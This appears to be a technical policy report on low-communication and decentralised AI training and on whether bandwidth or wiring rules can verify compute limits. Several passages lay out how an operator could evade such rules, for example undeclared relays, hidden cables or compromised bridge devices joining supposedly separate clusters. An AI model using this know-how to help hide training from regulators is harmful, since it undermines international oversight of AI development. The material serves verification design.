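Synchronising after every step keeps all copies of the model identical. DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, lets the copies diverge. Each worker trains its own copy for H steps, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The workers average these changes and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all start again. The update also includes momentum, so it continues partly in the direction of earlier updates. Adding momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

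Epoch AI reports that the DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between synchronisations, cutting communication by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of performance. The loss comes from merging copies of the model that have learned different things, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats it as a trade-off for less communication. The loss also grows with the number of workers. In later measurements that Epoch AI cites, going from one worker to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computation as a single site. This extrapolates far beyond the small experiments, and Epoch AI calls it naive.

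DiLoCo, from 2023, reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, since all the data moves at once while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times, and the chips keep computing while a fragment is in transit. According to Epoch AI, this method and 4-bit gradients together cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism. A cap on the peak rate would therefore have hindered DiLoCo much more than Streaming DiLoCo.

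Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets groups of chips train a model together without keeping pace with each other. The researchers split the model into 24 fragments and the chips into eight groups. At every step, each group sends one fragment to a central program on ordinary processors, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting long for slow groups. They trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for the ordinary method. Scores were also comparable for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models. The researchers say the method performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow, but their largest model is small by 2026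 standards.

One run in the same experiments used two generations of Google's chips, and the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added further variation. The model scored about as well as one from a fully synchronised run. Being able to mix chips in this way would help anyone assembling a cluster from whatever chips they can get.

Other recent methods relax different requirements. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), workers mix their parameters approximately instead of agreeing on one exact model, and the results range from comparable to DiLoCo's to nearly the same. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reduce the memory each participant needs by dividing a model's experts among the participants, so that none has to train the whole model.

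### The largest runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1, a model from the company Prime Intellect, was an early large test of training outside a data centre. It has 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. In each cycle, the servers calculated for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so they spent about 82% of the time calculating.

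Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues released in March 2026, is more than seven times as large. It is probably the largest usable model trained over the internet. On average, 17 participants contributed in each round, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, and anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. Participants uploaded their updates to a commercial storage service and downloaded each other's from there, without connecting directly.

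The participants synchronised every 30 steps and compressed their updates. Out of every 4,096 values, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant saved what it had not sent and added it to later updates, so the information arrived eventually.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of calculation and an average of 70 seconds of communication, with each participant limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a compressed update is still about 2 GB, which takes over two minutes to upload at 110 Mbit/s. With 20 participants, each must also download 19 updates, or 37 GB, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. The limits may have applied to each GPU rather than each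 participant, which would bring the download time close to 70 seconds. Downloading everything in 70 seconds requires about 4.3 Gbit/s per participant, roughly 1% of the speed of a single H100's network card.

With this kind of compression, each participant downloads every other participant's update, so downloads grow with the number of participants. With 20 participants, compression cuts downloads by a factor of about 15, not 146, compared with a ring, where the data each worker receives hardly grows as workers are added. The saving would shrink further in a larger network.

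The table compares the main internet runs with two models from ordinary data centres. The computation figures are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all five models in the same way.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU (%) |
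|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B does slightly better than the two data-centre models on MMLU but worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scores 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scores 84.3%. The models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow connections. LLaMA-2 is also a weak baseline because it dates from 2023. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024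 but is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports that his company, Macrocosmos, trained a 100-billion-parameter model by pipeline parallelism on 48 single A100s in five American data centres. The company compressed the intermediate results from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB, which cuts the transfer time from 1.3 seconds to 0.02 seconds at the median upload speed of 856 Mbit/s. Excluding pauses for synchronisation, training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's data, so the run demonstrates training speed but not the quality of a finished model. No participant had to hold the whole model, so the method avoids the memory constraint on a DiLoCo worker.

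The company 0G advertises a method called DiLoCoX at 107 billion parameters, but describes it as a general training framework, whereas Covenant-72B is a model that people can download. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a far larger run on the network that produced Covenant-72B, but the outcome of that run is unclear.

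### How far internet training can grow

All these runs used far less computation than the training of leading models. Epoch AI put the largest internet runs at the end of 2025 at up to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, but it probably amounts to an even smaller fraction of the largest current runs, because Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year.

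Bandwidth isn't the main obstacle to closing the gap. Epoch AI calculates that if INTELLECT-1 had used 4-bit values and sent only a quarter of them, the same connections could have supported a model eight times as large. Larger models usually train on more data, so this would have allowed about 64 times as much calculation. Sending data while the chips calculate could add another factor of four. Nobody has tested all these techniques together at scale, and each reduces quality somewhat.

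Gathering enough chips is the harder problem. Internet training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and if it and frontier training kept growing at their current rates, it would catch up in about five and a half years. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network of that size could complete 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about as many as GPT-4's training took. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷. From such comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

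This forecast is about volunteers and small companies, who have to attract other people's hardware. It offers less reassurance about a government or large company that already owns the chips and wants to hide that they work together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats training across a large company's own sites as a separate development from community training over the internet. Companies have a legitimate reason to train across sites, because a single site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, although it predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Lockwood notes in *Multicluster training* that Google has already trained Gemini across several sites.

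### Reinforcement learning

The calculations so far concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts usually takes more chip time than adjusting the parameters, and the chips used for writing need to exchange very little data with each other.

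In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the chips that generate text need fresh copies of the model, but they can use a version that is two to five steps old, so the new one can arrive while they work. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter. If a step takes ten minutes and the chips can fall five steps behind, each group of them has to receive about 21 MB/s. A group that generates 10,000 tokens per second sends back only 40 kB/s of text, at four bytes per token.

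Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model and coordinated more than 800 nodes. According to Epoch AI, the chips that wrote attempts did about four times as much calculation as the chips that adjusted the model. That ratio was partly a design choice, because the developers discarded groups of attempts that contained no useful signal. The chips that adjust the parameters still have to synchronise gradients. Prime Intellect ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

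Reinforcement learning traffic is lopsided, so a limit's effect depends on which direction it covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses connections just fast enough for generated text but too slow for gradients. Chips writing attempts for reinforcement learning could easily send their results through such a connection, and only a limit on incoming data would keep them from receiving new versions of the model.

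### Why a threshold ages

In a 2025 draft agreement, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, counted separate machines as one cluster if they were connected at more than 25 Gbit/s (3.1 GB/s). MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this was slower than the connections in AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. The 70-billion-parameter example needs 28 GB/s if the workers synchronise at every step, well above the threshold, but only 56 MB/s if they synchronise every 500 steps, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. After studying low-communication training, MIRI added a limit on memory to its definition of a cluster.

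DiLoCo already existed when MIRI chose the threshold, but there was less evidence then that such methods work for large models. The threshold became outdated as that evidence grew, not because anyone built faster networks. A regulator choosing a speed today would be just as uncertain about the methods of the next few years.

Faster chips partly offset this. By the formula above, a worker that calculates ten times as fast needs ten times the bandwidth to stay fully occupied, unless it synchronises less often. A fixed bandwidth cap therefore leaves a growing share of each new chip's computing capacity unused. But the new chip is still no slower than the old one, so training that was possible under the cap remains possible.

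Developers also differ in how much waste they will accept. A company in a commercial race might reject a method that doubles its training time, while a government with a secret programme might accept it. Some speeds are too slow even for a patient developer. At 1 MB/s, a worker in the 70-billion-parameter example would need more than 19 hours to send its gradients at 4 bits per value, after less than an hour and a half of calculation. Training would take about 14 times as long as with a fast connection. Stronger compression or less frequent synchronisation would shorten that but somewhat reduce the model's quality. But a threshold as low as 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) would be hard to apply to ordinary computers, because a typical home connection uploads more than seven times as fast.

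## What if there is no direct link but the chips can exchange data just as fast?

If a rule names a type of link, such as NVLink, an operator has two ways to replace the direct link. The operator can send the data through another port on the chip, or put an active device between two chips that a cable would otherwise join. Using another port usually lowers the speed, but adding an active device need not.

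### A chip without its fastest port

An H100 in a typical server can send 450 GB/s in one direction over NVLink and 64 GB/s over PCIe, and it has a 50 GB/s network card. If a rule forbids NVLink, the chip can send at most 64 GB/s, about a seventh of the NVLink rate. The network card's 50 GB/s doesn't add to that, because the chip reaches the card through the PCIe port.

Real software gets less than that. Shen and colleagues measured the side routes in an H800 server, which has the same PCIe ports and network cards. When two GPUs combined their results over all routes at once, they reached 175 GB/s, compared with 139 GB/s over NVLink alone. PCIe and the network cards carried 21% of the traffic, or about 37 GB/s. The shortfall is partly because data on the PCIe route stops in the host's memory on the way, and partly because the GPU's driver often runs transfers one after the other even when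 the software starts them together.

With eight GPUs, the side routes made the same operation only 2% faster. A ring of eight needs 14 rounds, and the side routes add their longer delay to each one. An operation with seven rounds, in which the GPUs collect data without adding it up, was still 24% faster.

Host memory can also become the bottleneck when many chips use it at once. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind a Chinese company's AI model, estimates that running ten full-width PCIe 5.0 ports at full speed takes about 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which is hard to get from conventional memory. Each chip in a fully loaded server may therefore get less than the 64 GB/s ceiling.

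Banning one type of link has less effect as the other ports get faster. On a GB300, the host link and the network card have separate paths and together carry 300 GB/s, a third of the NVLink rate. A Rubin GPU's host link alone carries 450 GB/s, as much as an H100's NVLink, although it connects only to a processor that the GPU shares with one other GPU.

### Which training survives the cut

The table applies the drop from 450 to 64 GB/s to the earlier examples. The first two rows are for the 72-billion-parameter model on eight chips, which need 0.28 seconds of calculation for a text of 2,048 tokens. The third row is for a worker that trains a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 seconds of calculation per step and sends its gradients through a single port.

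| Method | Exchange at 450 GB/s | Exchange at 64 GB/s | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, all exchanges for one text | 0.04 s | 0.29 s | About 80% longer |
| Pipeline parallelism, one result passed on | 0.07 ms | 0.5 ms | Negligible |
| Data parallelism, one synchronisation in a pause | 0.6 s | 4.4 s | About 35% longer |

Data parallelism loses no speed if the chips send data while they calculate, because the worker then needs only 28 GB/s. Tensor parallelism is affected most, but a developer who loses NVLink can use pipeline parallelism instead. This leaves some chips idle for part of each step, because those at the end of the pipeline wait for work when the step begins and finish before those at the start.

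*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100 GPUs that DeepSeek built, initially without NVLink. Each server had eight GPUs sharing one 25 GB/s network card, while NVIDIA's own server for eight A100s has nine such cards. The GPUs sent their gradients to the host processor, which added them up while the GPUs went on calculating. On these servers, this method was faster than NVIDIA's standard communication library.

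The design suited the models of 2021, many of which had fewer than a billion parameters. When large language models arrived, DeepSeek added NVLink bridges, each joining a pair of GPUs. This suggests that the slower routes had become a handicap. An and colleagues report about 83% of the performance of NVIDIA's server at roughly half the cost, but the 83% figure measures matrix multiplication, not communication.

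The cluster also had a narrow point, because only a limited number of links connected its two zones of about 600 servers each. DeepSeek's scheduling software let at most one job span both zones and made sure that only one pair of servers communicated across the gap. According to An and colleagues, even jobs on all the servers ran efficiently. The servers can add up gradients within each zone first, so only one total has to cross in each direction. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that total is 140 GB, which takes 5.6 seconds to send over one 25 GB/s network card. Data parallelism across thousands of GPUs can therefore work over a narrow connection.

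### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek-V3 is probably the best-documented large model trained on chips with deliberately slowed links. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, seven times as many as for Covenant-72B. The cluster had 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. NVLink and its switches connected the GPUs within a server, and each GPU had a 50 GB/s InfiniBand card for traffic between servers.

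The H800's NVLink, which Nvidia slowed to get under the October 2022 threshold, has a nominal rate of 200 GB/s in each direction. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts the rate software can achieve at about 160 GB/s.

DeepSeek's engineers divided the work to suit these links. They used no tensor parallelism in training, which the technical report attributes to memory savings and the later hardware paper to the slow NVLink. They split the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

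Expert parallelism then caused most of the difficulty. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, which could be in eight different servers, so a GPU might send the same token through its network card eight times. The engineers restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. The GPU sends one copy to each of these servers, where the GPU in the same position forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers. Sending tokens to the experts at 8 bits per number instead of 16 halves that part of the traffic again.

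Communication still took about as long as calculation. The engineers hid the delay with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches into both ends of the pipeline and pairs them, so that a GPU calculates for one batch while exchanging data for another. DualPipe requires two copies of the parameters, and it used 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, or 15%, to move data.

On the full cluster, a training step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds of idle time in the pipeline. At that rate, the cluster could process 14.8 trillion tokens in 54 days. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that the GPUs achieved nearly 44% of their peak 16-bit speed. This figure overstates their efficiency because they did most of the calculation at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high.

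The run shows that chips below the 600 GB/s threshold could train a large and successful model. It is weaker evidence of how much the slower NVLink hindered DeepSeek, because there is no matching run on H100s. Some of the 15% would have gone to communication on H100s too, since data would still have to travel between servers.

The network cards, which are as fast as those in a typical H100 server, were the bottleneck in the exchange between experts. NVLink, which the October 2022 rule had slowed, could still serve an average of 3.2 experts per server without adding any time. A token that went to four servers used only two experts in each, so this design did not need NVLink at full speed.

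The lower limit of 100 GB/s considered earlier would have allowed each chip 50 GB/s in each direction, all of which the network card alone could use. Other restrictions may have mattered more to DeepSeek than link speed. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", which the hardware paper does not specify.

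### More speed from the same wires

Software also affects how well a program uses a network. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SyclKittens*, tested this on a server with 12 Intel GPUs, arranged in pairs with a fast link inside each pair and slower links between pairs. Each GPU held a twelfth of the rows of a matrix and needed the rest for a multiplication. In the simple version, every GPU fetched each missing piece for itself, so the same piece crossed the slow links twice to reach both members of a pair. In the improved version, it crossed once, and the GPU that received it passed a copy to its partner over the fast link.

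For the smaller of two matrix sizes, the simple version reached 38% of the speed that the GPUs achieved without any communication. The improved version reached 82%, making it 2.15 times as fast on the same chips and wires. For the larger size, it was 1.42 times as fast. Part of the gain reflects the choice of baseline, since another, better-tuned version that ignored the layout of the links reached 47% on the smaller size.

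This test covered one operation, and a complete training run would probably gain less. Li and colleagues studied whole training jobs and found that dividing the work better raised training speed by up to 36% over Megatron-LM, a widely used training program.

Such gains are a problem for any rule that measures the speed a program achieves, since a software update could push a machine over the limit. An update does not change the maximum flow between two chips, which depends only on the links. Maximum flow is a less complete guide when several chips need the same data, because the calculation assumes that every node passes on exactly what it receives. A chip can copy data, so one delivery over a slow link can serve two or more chips. Copying cannot increase the amount of different data that crosses a cut, so the cut's total bandwidth is still a valid upper limit.

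Writing such software takes expertise, though AI systems can supply some of it. Jiang and colleagues gave AI coding models a version of the same task. With only Intel's documentation, the best program by Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 48% of the speed of an expert-written one. With a library that included routines for the two kinds of link, its best program reached 93%, but the median of its three attempts was only 51%, so it did not reach the higher speed reliably.

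### Relays

An operator can also remove a direct link without losing any bandwidth. Suppose the operator replaces the cable between the NVLink ports of chips A and B with two cables and a relay that can forward 450 GB/s in both directions at once. A and B are no longer directly wired together, but A can still send data to B just as fast. The table compares this with removing NVLink altogether and includes the 64 GB/s that each chip can send through its PCIe port.

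| Connection between A and B | Direct link? | A can send B (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink cable | Yes | 514 |
| NVLink through a relay | No | 514 |
| PCIe port only | No | 64 |

A wiring rule treats the last two rows alike, although one is eight times as fast as the other. A capability rule instead groups the first two together, which is correct if the aim is to keep A and B from training together.

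Matching NVLink takes a powerful relay. An ordinary server acting as the relay would need nine 50 GB/s network cards for each chip. However, operators don't have to build such relays, because manufacturers already include them in their fastest machines as switches.

NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks have no direct links between GPUs. Devraj and colleagues note that manufacturers plan switched groups of up to 1,152 GPUs, and that Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 accelerators through an all-to-all network. A test for direct cables can therefore rank machines badly. It would count the bridged pairs of GPUs in DeepSeek's old A100 cluster but count none in its H800 cluster, where every GPU had far more bandwidth to the rest of its server.

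The result of such a test can also change between product generations. The Intel GPUs that Jiang and colleagues used have direct links between packages, but Intel's planned successor, Crescent Island, will connect GPUs through PCIe switches.

A wiring rule could instead count all chips joined by switches as linked. That would cover the racks, but it would also cover the whole building unless the rule had a speed threshold, and adding one would effectively make it a capability rule.

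Accelerators can also relay data. In DeepSeek's H800 cluster, GPUs routinely forwarded tokens to their neighbours. Shen and colleagues describe FuseLink, in which idle GPUs forward other GPUs' traffic so that it can use several network cards. A rule that exempts traffic through "networking equipment" or counts only switches as relays would therefore miss some routes.

DeepSeek also ran an experiment that came close to changing the wiring without changing the communication capability. Its engineers had divided the network between servers into eight separate planes, one for each GPU position in a server. Each GPU could reach 255 others through its own plane and 7 over NVLink inside its server, but it had to send data for the remaining 1,785 through another GPU's network card. The engineers then rearranged the network into a single plane, which gives every network card a route to every other,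 and trained the same model again. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day with separate planes and 272.5 billion with a single plane, a difference within measurement error.

The two networks were equivalent for this training run largely because of the software. A GPU first sent each token to the GPU in the same position in another server, which was in the same plane, so the missing routes were rarely needed. A program that ignored the layout might have run more slowly. But an inspector who judged the two networks by which GPUs had a network route to each other would have found them very different.

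### When a relay's delay matters

A relay with enough bandwidth still adds some delay. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports how long a 64-byte message takes to travel between servers. Over InfiniBand, it takes 2.8 microseconds if both servers connect to the same switch and 3.7 if they connect to different ones. In a two-layer network like DeepSeek's, the longer path passes through two additional switches, so each adds about half a microsecond. With RDMA over Ethernet, a cheaper alternative, the times are 3.6 and 5.6 microseconds, or about one microsecond per additional switch. An improvised relay that runs in software would probably be slower.

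Tensor parallelism is the most sensitive to such delays. In the example with 72 billion parameters, eight chips make 320 exchanges for each text. If they use a ring, each exchange takes 14 rounds, so the chips complete 4,480 rounds in about 0.32 seconds. A relay that adds 1 microsecond to every round makes training 1.4% slower, and one that adds 10 microseconds makes it 14% slower. At 100 microseconds, training takes more than twice as long. The delays barely affect data parallelism. With eight workers and one synchronisation per 10-second step, even 100 microseconds per round adds only 1.4 milliseconds to each step.

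O'Gara and colleagues mention a proposal to increase the latency of PCIe connections so that operators cannot easily use them in place of NVLink. By the same arithmetic, this would hinder tensor parallelism but barely affect data parallelism.

Delay matters more when links are fast and messages are small, as when a trained model generates text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that if each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, one round trip to the experts takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s and 6.7 microseconds at 900 GB/s. An extra microsecond of delay would lengthen the slower trip by under 1% and the faster one by 15%. These figures are theoretical, and real systems are slower.

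In training, a microsecond is small next to the hundreds or thousands of microseconds that GPUs with identical work already spend waiting for each other. Devraj and colleagues trace 78% of this waiting to small variations in how long matrix multiplications take. A relay adds to the wait, because the data still has to pass through it after the last GPU is ready. But an operator would have little reason to avoid a good switch just to save one microsecond, and a capability rule that ignored all routes with an extra microsecond of delay would exclude connections that work well for training.

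### What a direct link stands for besides speed

The case for wiring rules is stronger when speed is not the only concern. A direct link can be evidence of where a chip is, which chip it is, who can read its data and whether the list of chips is complete. A relay can make all of this evidence unreliable without changing the bandwidth.

A verifier who knows only that two chips can exchange 450 GB/s knows much less about where they are than one who has traced a passive copper cable between them. At NVLink speeds, such a cable works over a few metres at most, so the chips must be in the same rack or in neighbouring racks. With relays and optical fibre, they could be in different buildings. Each kilometre of fibre adds about 5 microseconds of delay, which many training methods tolerate.

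A direct link also helps a verifier establish which chip is replying. If the verifier sends a question down a cable with no active device in it, the reply comes from the chip at the other end. A relay can pass the question to a chip elsewhere and return its reply. The signature on that reply will be genuine, but it proves only that the chip is reachable. Response time can help expose a relay, within limits.

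Encryption protects confidentiality better than direct wiring does. A relay between two chips handles all the data they exchange, which may include a model's parameters, and could copy it. Someone with physical access might also listen in on a direct cable. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that accelerators encrypt everything they send to each other, which would keep the data secret from both the relay and anyone tapping the cable. The H100 already has circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic, but NVLink ports would probably need their own.

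Wiring information is hardest to replace when compiling the inventory. An auditor needs a list of every device that took part in a training run, but as O'Gara and colleagues point out, no single device can identify all the others. A host processor can detect the ports of its own server, and a network card or switch can identify only the devices attached to it. If every device reports its neighbours truthfully, an auditor can match the two ends of each cable and see whether any are missing. This method fails if there is an undeclared relay, because any number of chips could be connected through it.

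A switch that the operator has declared and the auditor has checked does not have this effect, because the auditor can count what is attached to each port. An inventory depends less on whether a connection contains an active device than on whether that device is listed. A rule could therefore require a complete wiring plan, including switches, without treating direct links differently.

Neither kind of information is reliable if devices on the plan do not behave as declared. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could act as a bridge between supposedly separate clusters, at much lower cost than tampering with every chip. The wiring plan might look correct, but a capability calculated from it would be too low. A fast enough bridge would violate a limit on communication between the clusters, but a rule against direct cables might not cover it.

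## What can be proved about a link, and what about communication speed?

An undeclared relay can make a wiring plan wrong without slowing the connection, so a regulator has to know what evidence would support a claim about chips. Researchers call the party that makes the claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. A prover might claim any of the following about two chips:

- A direct link joins them.
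- No direct link joins them.
- They can exchange data at a rate of at least B.
- They cannot exchange data faster than B.

### Why messages cannot show a cable

A chip can hold a secret key and sign messages with it, so that a verifier knows which chip sent them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how to build a whole cluster on such keys. They would give each AI chip a small, auditable "guarantee processor" and seal both in an enclosure. A cluster then forms in four steps:

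1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others, with a unique ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its chip's partners in a local table, or requests them from an outside authority that can approve or refuse the connection.
3. Each guarantee processor makes a session key at random and sends it, encrypted, to the approved partners.
4. From then on, the chip's outgoing data is encrypted with that key, and only those partners can read it.

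A verifier who trusts the enclosures learns which chips were able to work together. This takes fairly little computation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use about 3% of the chip's computing power. But the records don't show whether a cable connects the chips directly, because encrypted data can cross any number of switches. They also don't show how fast the chips can communicate, although the authority could attach a bandwidth limit to its approval. The evidence of identity has a weakness too. Each chip uses one session key for all its partners, so an attacker who breaks into one partner can forge messages from that chip.

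The difficulty applies to any message, because a relay can pass on a signed answer unchanged. The verifier has to measure or inspect something physical to learn about the cable.

### What the time of a reply shows

Response time is the easiest thing to measure from outside. As in the location checks described earlier, it limits how far away the responder can be:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

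Signals travel through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. A prover can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick reply therefore shows that the responder is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls this "one-sided evidence".

Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented GPUs. For a B200, 169 internet measurement stations at known positions timed their connections to the GPU's host. One station reported a physically impossible time, which they attribute to a wrong registered position. The other 168 placed the host within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The nearest station received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the host was at most 79 km away. The limit would be 118 km if the prover had used radio,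 which travels at almost the speed of light. In another test, on a machine said to be in Sofia, the tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, and the measurements did not rule out Reykjavik.

Timing is much less useful over the length of a cable. A signal takes about 10 nanoseconds to travel along two metres of copper, while a chip may need hundreds of nanoseconds to answer. A simple repeater in the middle might add only tens of nanoseconds, which the verifier would notice only if it knew the chip's own response time almost exactly. A reply after one microsecond shows only that the responder is within about 100 metres.

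A quick reply may also come from the wrong device. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this with a fingerprint of the GPU, based on how long each of its processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. The pattern stayed almost constant during six hours at full load and always distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000. These are different products, so the result doesn't show that the method can tell two chips of the same model apart. For that, they rely on earlier research. The timed replies for the B200 came from a network port on the host, and one fingerprint snapshot of the whole GPU takes about 2.5 seconds. A host near the measurement stations could therefore answer on time and then fetch the fingerprint from a GPU on another continent. To prevent this, the GPU itself would have to calculate the timed reply.

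### Showing that a direct link exists

An inspector can show that a cable joins two chips by following it from port to port, and can confirm that it carries traffic by unplugging it while the chips exchange data. These checks are good evidence for the day of the visit, but the operator can move the cable afterward.

If an inspector checks the wiring and then seals it in an enclosure, the evidence lasts longer because the wiring stays as the inspector saw it until somebody opens the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between enclosures that show signs of a break-in afterwards (tamper-evident) and those that react at once by erasing keys or destroying the chip (tamper-responsive). A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for claims about the past, provided that inspectors come back to look at it. A promise about the future needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because the operator could break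 a tamper-evident one and accept being caught.

An enclosure can surround anything from one chip to an entire data centre. Larger ones are quicker to design but more likely to contain a part that fails and needs replacing. O'Gara and colleagues list two unsolved problems: confirming from a distance that a sealed pod is intact, and securely replacing a broken chip inside it. Petrie and Aarne believe a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they cannot say what that would cost per device.

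Signed messages are more useful when the hardware is in an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe walls containing a conductive mesh whose electrical properties produce a secret key. Breaking the wall alters the mesh and destroys the key, so a new signature is evidence that the wall is intact. The signature also indirectly confirms the wiring inside, but only if an inspector checked it before the enclosure was closed.

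*ChipletQuake* (2025) also describes a way for a chip to check its immediate surroundings. It applies to processors made of several small pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. One chiplet draws current in a pattern set by a one-time key and measures the electrical response, which depends on the neighbouring chiplets and the base that connects them. Comparing this response with an earlier reference measurement can reveal a change. The test avoids the weakness of signed messages because its evidence is the electrical behaviour of the parts themselves. But it works only within a single package, where the parts share a power supply, so it cannot check a cable between servers.

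Measured speed gives some hints about wiring, though they can mislead. *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (2019) reports tests on two versions of NVIDIA's DGX-1 server. NVLink bandwidth differed between GPUs joined by two links and those joined by one, so a speed test could distinguish these connections. Over PCIe, however, two GPUs attached to the same switch had slightly less bandwidth than pairs attached to different ones, so a verifier who assumed that the fastest pairs were the most closely wired would have misidentified which GPUs shared a switch.

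### Showing that no direct link exists

A failed connection test is poor evidence that two chips have no link, since the operator can switch off a port before the test. To rule out a link, an inspector has to account for every port it could use. An H100 has 18 NVLink connections, each carrying 25 GB/s in each direction. If all 18 lead to declared partners, none is left for an undeclared one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer could similarly show that it did not train a forbidden model by accounting for all the computation its chips did.

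Random checks work much better for showing that links are present than for showing that one is absent. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the general formula. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In their example, 3,200 checks of data traffic records would reveal 0.1% misreporting with a probability of 96%. The same formula applies to cables. If an operator claims that all 5,000 cables in a rack are in place but 500 are missing, an inspector who checks 50 places at random will find a gap with a probability of more than 99%. If the operator has instead hidden one extra cable among 5,000, an inspector who checks 500 has a 10% chance of finding it.

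A prover may need only one hidden connection to cheat, because data parallelism can work over a narrow link between two large groups of chips. Petrie and Aarne note that somebody could apparently break certain Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could do so on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without being noticed. This is much less reassuring if cheating requires opening one or two enclosures rather than thousands.

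Even complete success would prove little about communication, since the chips could still exchange data at full speed through switches.

### A timed test of speed

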